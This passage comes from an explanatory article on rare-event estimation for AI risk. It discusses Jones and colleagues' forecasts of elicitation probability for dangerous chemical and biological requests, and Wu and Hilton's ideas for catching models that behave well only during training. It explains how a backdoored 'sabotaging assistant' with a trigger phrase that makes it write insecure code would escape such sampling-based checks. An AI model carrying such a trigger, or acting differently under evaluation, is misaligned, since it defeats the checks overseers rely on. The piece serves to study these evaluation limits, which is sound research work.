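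Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%.

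Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and drew the test queries and later queries from the same distribution. In practice, users may find new uses for a model, and attackers can change their requests after seeing its answers. The paper leaves both problems for later research.

A planted trigger would make the forecast wrong even if the distribution stayed the same. The method assumes that the highest risks in a sample lie on a smooth curve that continues to rarer queries. With the sabotaging assistant, the elicitation probability is very low for nearly every request but close to 100% for a request containing the trigger phrase, so a sample of a thousand ordinary requests wouldn't reveal the jump.

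### From an estimate to a bound

Researchers could in principle apply rare-event estimation to explanations as well as models, by estimating the probability that an explanation and the model disagree by more than ε. A reliable estimate would provide something like the weaker guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues consider achievable. None of these studies of rare events estimated how often an explanation and a model disagree.

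The estimate would apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs, which would have to include the trigger phrase. To detect models that behave well only during training, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every input some probability, but that probability could be extremely small. If the inputs were random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular five-token phrase would appear at a given position about once in 3 × 10²³ inputs, while the rarest outputs in their experiments occurred about once in a billion.

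On random text, the assistant would also write insecure code by accident far more often than it would encounter the phrase. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of a catastrophe would therefore have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. Writing such a definition would require a very specific idea of the danger, which is hardest to form when nobody has thought of that danger.
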